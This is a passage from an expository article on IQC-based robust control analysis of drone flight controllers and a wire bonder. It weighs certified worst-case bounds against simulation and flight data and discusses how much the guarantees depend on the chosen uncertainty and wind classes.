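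The aerodynamic bounds come from comparing the model's predictions with accelerometer data at each time step. Palframan removed outliers before setting the bounds, because covering the largest errors would have led to unrealistic worst cases. Taken at face value, the group's own recordings therefore contradict the constraint. The outliers may come from noise or gusts rather than from the coefficients, but that is an additional assumption.

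For saturation, the Zames–Falb constraint works only if the aircraft is stable without control, and most aircraft models are not. Palframan instead assumed that saturation removes at most 10% of each command, so the certificate covers only commands up to 11% beyond an actuator's limit.

Simplifying the model introduced a further weakness. The uncertain mass, center of gravity and moments of inertia appeared 2,498 times in Δ, which made the analysis intractable. An approximation reduced the count to 16, with an added uncertain component to account for its error. However, Palframan computed that error only on a grid of parameter values, so its size between grid points is unproven.

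The table compares four controllers by their gain from disturbances, such as wind and sensor noise, to position error. The lower bounds come from specific uncertainties in the class, and the upper bounds come from the IQC test.

| Controller | Gain without uncertainty | Worst case, lower bound | Worst case, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 93.4 | 104 |
| 2 | 9.11 | 27.8 | 43.1 |
| 3 | 5.93 | 19.4 | 23.1 |
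| 4 | 3.60 | none found | none found |

The worst-case ranges of the first three controllers do not overlap, so their order is certain for this class of uncertainties. Controller 4 looks best without uncertainty, but the test could not certify it even with all uncertainties reduced to 40% of their assumed size. Palframan then ran 500 nonlinear simulations per controller, with steady wind, turbulence, delays and sensor noise. The first three controllers ranked in the same order, and controller 4 was unstable in every run.

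The analysis also showed which uncertainties degrade controller 3 the most. Errors in mass, center of gravity and inertia, together with the approximation error, raised the certified gain by 70%. Actuator and propulsion errors raised it by 43%, and aerodynamic errors by 39%. All of them together raised it by 290%, far more than the sum of the three separate increases, so studying one group at a time would badly underestimate the risk.

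### What happened in flight

The Virginia Tech group also flew the aircraft. *Reconstructions of physical flight*, by Palframan, Fry and Farhood, shows three controllers in winds from calm to strong. Controllers 1 and 3 appear in strong winds, but controller 2 appears only in medium and weaker winds, so comparing their position errors directly would be unfair. Dividing the size of the error by the size of the disturbance gives a fairer measure, but it requires a good estimate of the wind.

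Fry's *Robust Control Tools for Validating UAS Flight Controllers* uses this ratio to compare analysis, simulation and flight. The study covers five types of controller flying a racetrack-shaped path. Some follow the path without a schedule, while others must reach each point at a set time. The results for one path-following controller were as follows.

| Source | Ratio of error to disturbance |
|---|---|
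| Largest in simulation | 0.74 |
| Largest in flight | 1.64 |
| IQC upper bound | 2.82 |

The largest ratio in flight was more than twice the largest in simulation, so the simulations missed something that raised the ratio substantially. The IQC bound of 2.82 was 72% above the largest ratio in flight. Some of that difference may be conservatism in the bound, and some may reflect conditions that the flights did not encounter. A flight ratio above the bound would have shown that the model, the constraints or the wind estimate was wrong, but not which one.

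One case favors the analysis more strongly. The IQC test did not certify an early PID controller (which responds to the error, its integral and its rate of change) as robust, while simulations predicted that it would be. The controller failed in flight. Failure to certify a controller can still be a false alarm, however, and this one case does not show how often false alarms occur.

Fry also extended the analysis to other paths by treating the path's radius of curvature as an uncertain component. A single certificate then covers every level path whose turns are not too tight.

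For short maneuvers, a bound on the aircraft's final position is more useful than an energy bound. Fry obtains one by setting the output to zero at every step except the last, so that the output's energy equals the squared position error at the final step. With a time-varying model, this method bounds the aircraft's position after a split-S, a half roll followed by a descending half loop. The example is a computation that assumes a known starting state. The same method suits a rocket's ascent, during which the mass and aerodynamic forces change continuously.

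### Turning measured frequency responses into constraints

An engineer can also design a controller directly from measurements, without equations of motion. In *Robust Data-Driven Controller Synthesis from Sampled and Uncertain Frequency Response Estimates*, Spin, Heemels and colleagues (2026) did this for a commercial wire bonder, a machine that connects computer chips to their packaging with fine wires. They tested the controller on the machine.

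They drove the machine's two-axis stage with ten different signals containing 247 frequencies, and repeated each signal ten times. At each frequency, the response is a 2 × 2 matrix of complex numbers, or eight real numbers. The scatter of the measurements gives an ellipsoid in eight dimensions that contains the true response with a probability of about 95.45%.

At that confidence level, about 11 of the 247 ellipsoids should miss the true response. But Spin and colleagues enclose each ellipsoid in a much larger polytope with nine corners, the fewest possible in eight dimensions. If the errors are normally distributed with the estimated spread, each polytope misses the true response with a probability of at most about 0.03%, so all 247 contain it with a probability of at least 92%. The polytopes also make the analysis more conservative, because each corner lies eight times as far from the center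 as the edge of the ellipsoid in the same direction.

Between two measured frequencies, Spin and colleagues assume the response is a weighted average of one point from each neighboring polytope, with weights that change linearly with frequency. On each interval they use a constant multiplier, chosen so that the test expression is convex in the system's response. If the expression is negative at every corner of both polytopes, it is negative throughout the interval. This check replaces the KYP lemma, which requires a state-space model.

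The controller's response also curves between the measured frequencies. The designers know the functions from which they build the controller, so they can calculate how far these depart from a straight line and add the difference to the uncertainty. In practice they approximate the difference by dense sampling. They have no such knowledge of the machine, so a narrow resonance between two measured frequencies could violate the interpolation assumption without appearing in the data, like the lightly damped vibration that a frequency grid missed in the section on the KYP lemma. The guarantee over the whole frequency range therefore depends on an assumption that the measurements cannot confirm.

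The design procedure starts from a controller that already stabilizes the machine, then alternates between improving the multipliers and the controller. On the wire bonder, the final controller gave stable, well-damped motion at a range of positions. Spin and colleagues plot the tracking errors and the calculated sensitivity to disturbances but give no numerical stability margin. They also withhold the sampling frequency for confidentiality, which makes the experiment harder to reproduce. The successful run is good evidence that the controller works, but weaker evidence for the interpolation assumption, because a machine can violate that assumption and still run smoothly.

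### How much of the guarantee depends on the chosen class?

Engineers who use IQC analysis this way value it mainly for screening controllers before flight tests. Palframan cites a 2002 US Department of Defense report that attributed 26% of recorded drone mishaps to problems with flight controllers. Flight tests are expensive and cover few conditions, while an IQC analysis can rank controllers and identify the most damaging uncertainties in advance. *On Integral Quadratic Constraint Theory and Robust Control of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) reports that numerous flight tests showed the method can predict loss of control and compare controllers.

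Critics can argue that the guarantee depends mostly on the choice of uncertainty class, which an engineer makes before the solver starts. Palframan agrees that this choice is the main difficulty: the class has to represent the aircraft without becoming too conservative or too computationally demanding to analyze. In Fry's later table for the same framework, the ranges for the six aerodynamic coefficients are about three to seven times as wide as Palframan's, so a certificate for Palframan's ranges would not cover Fry's.

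The data may not determine a unique class either. *An Aerodynamic Feedforward-Feedback Architecture for Tailsitter Control in Hybrid Flight Regimes* (2023) does not use IQCs, but it reports the same problem for an aircraft that takes off vertically and then tips over to fly forward. Two coefficients describe how the bound on the aerodynamic error depends on the velocity error, and the data do not determine them uniquely.

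The description of the wind matters as much as the description of the aircraft. Fry used signal IQCs, which are quadratic inequalities on the disturbances themselves, to restrict the wind to a constant part plus typical turbulence and the sensor errors to white noise. These restrictions lowered the uncertain aircraft's certified gain below the gain of the exactly known aircraft with arbitrary disturbances. When Fry allowed more general winds, the ranking of the controllers reversed.

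This reversal weakens the claim that rankings are reliable even when the numbers are not. A ranking is much more convincing if it stays the same under reasonable changes to both the uncertainties and the disturbances. If it changes, the engineer has to find out which winds the aircraft will encounter. That can be hard for the US Navy's Naval Air Systems Command, which, according to Virginia Tech, also has to certify drones with little design documentation.

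Proofs about a controller's software depend on measured bounds too. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) uses IQCs to verify that the states and outputs of a small aircraft's controller stay within limits. The proof assumes bounds on the controller's inputs, which come from flight-test data. If a later flight produces larger inputs, the code is still correct, but the proved limits no longer apply.

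Worst-case analysis can still improve testing when the class is uncertain, by suggesting cases that random sampling would miss. *Robust H∞ Controller Design For INDI-Controlled Quadrotor Using Online Parameter Identification* (2026), which uses a related method without IQCs, tested a controller in 1,000 random simulations and then added the worst case identified by the analysis. The slowest actuators caused an overshoot of 11.8% before the responses converged again. The researchers also tested the controller in flight. They acknowledge that their simulations may not include the absolute worst case.
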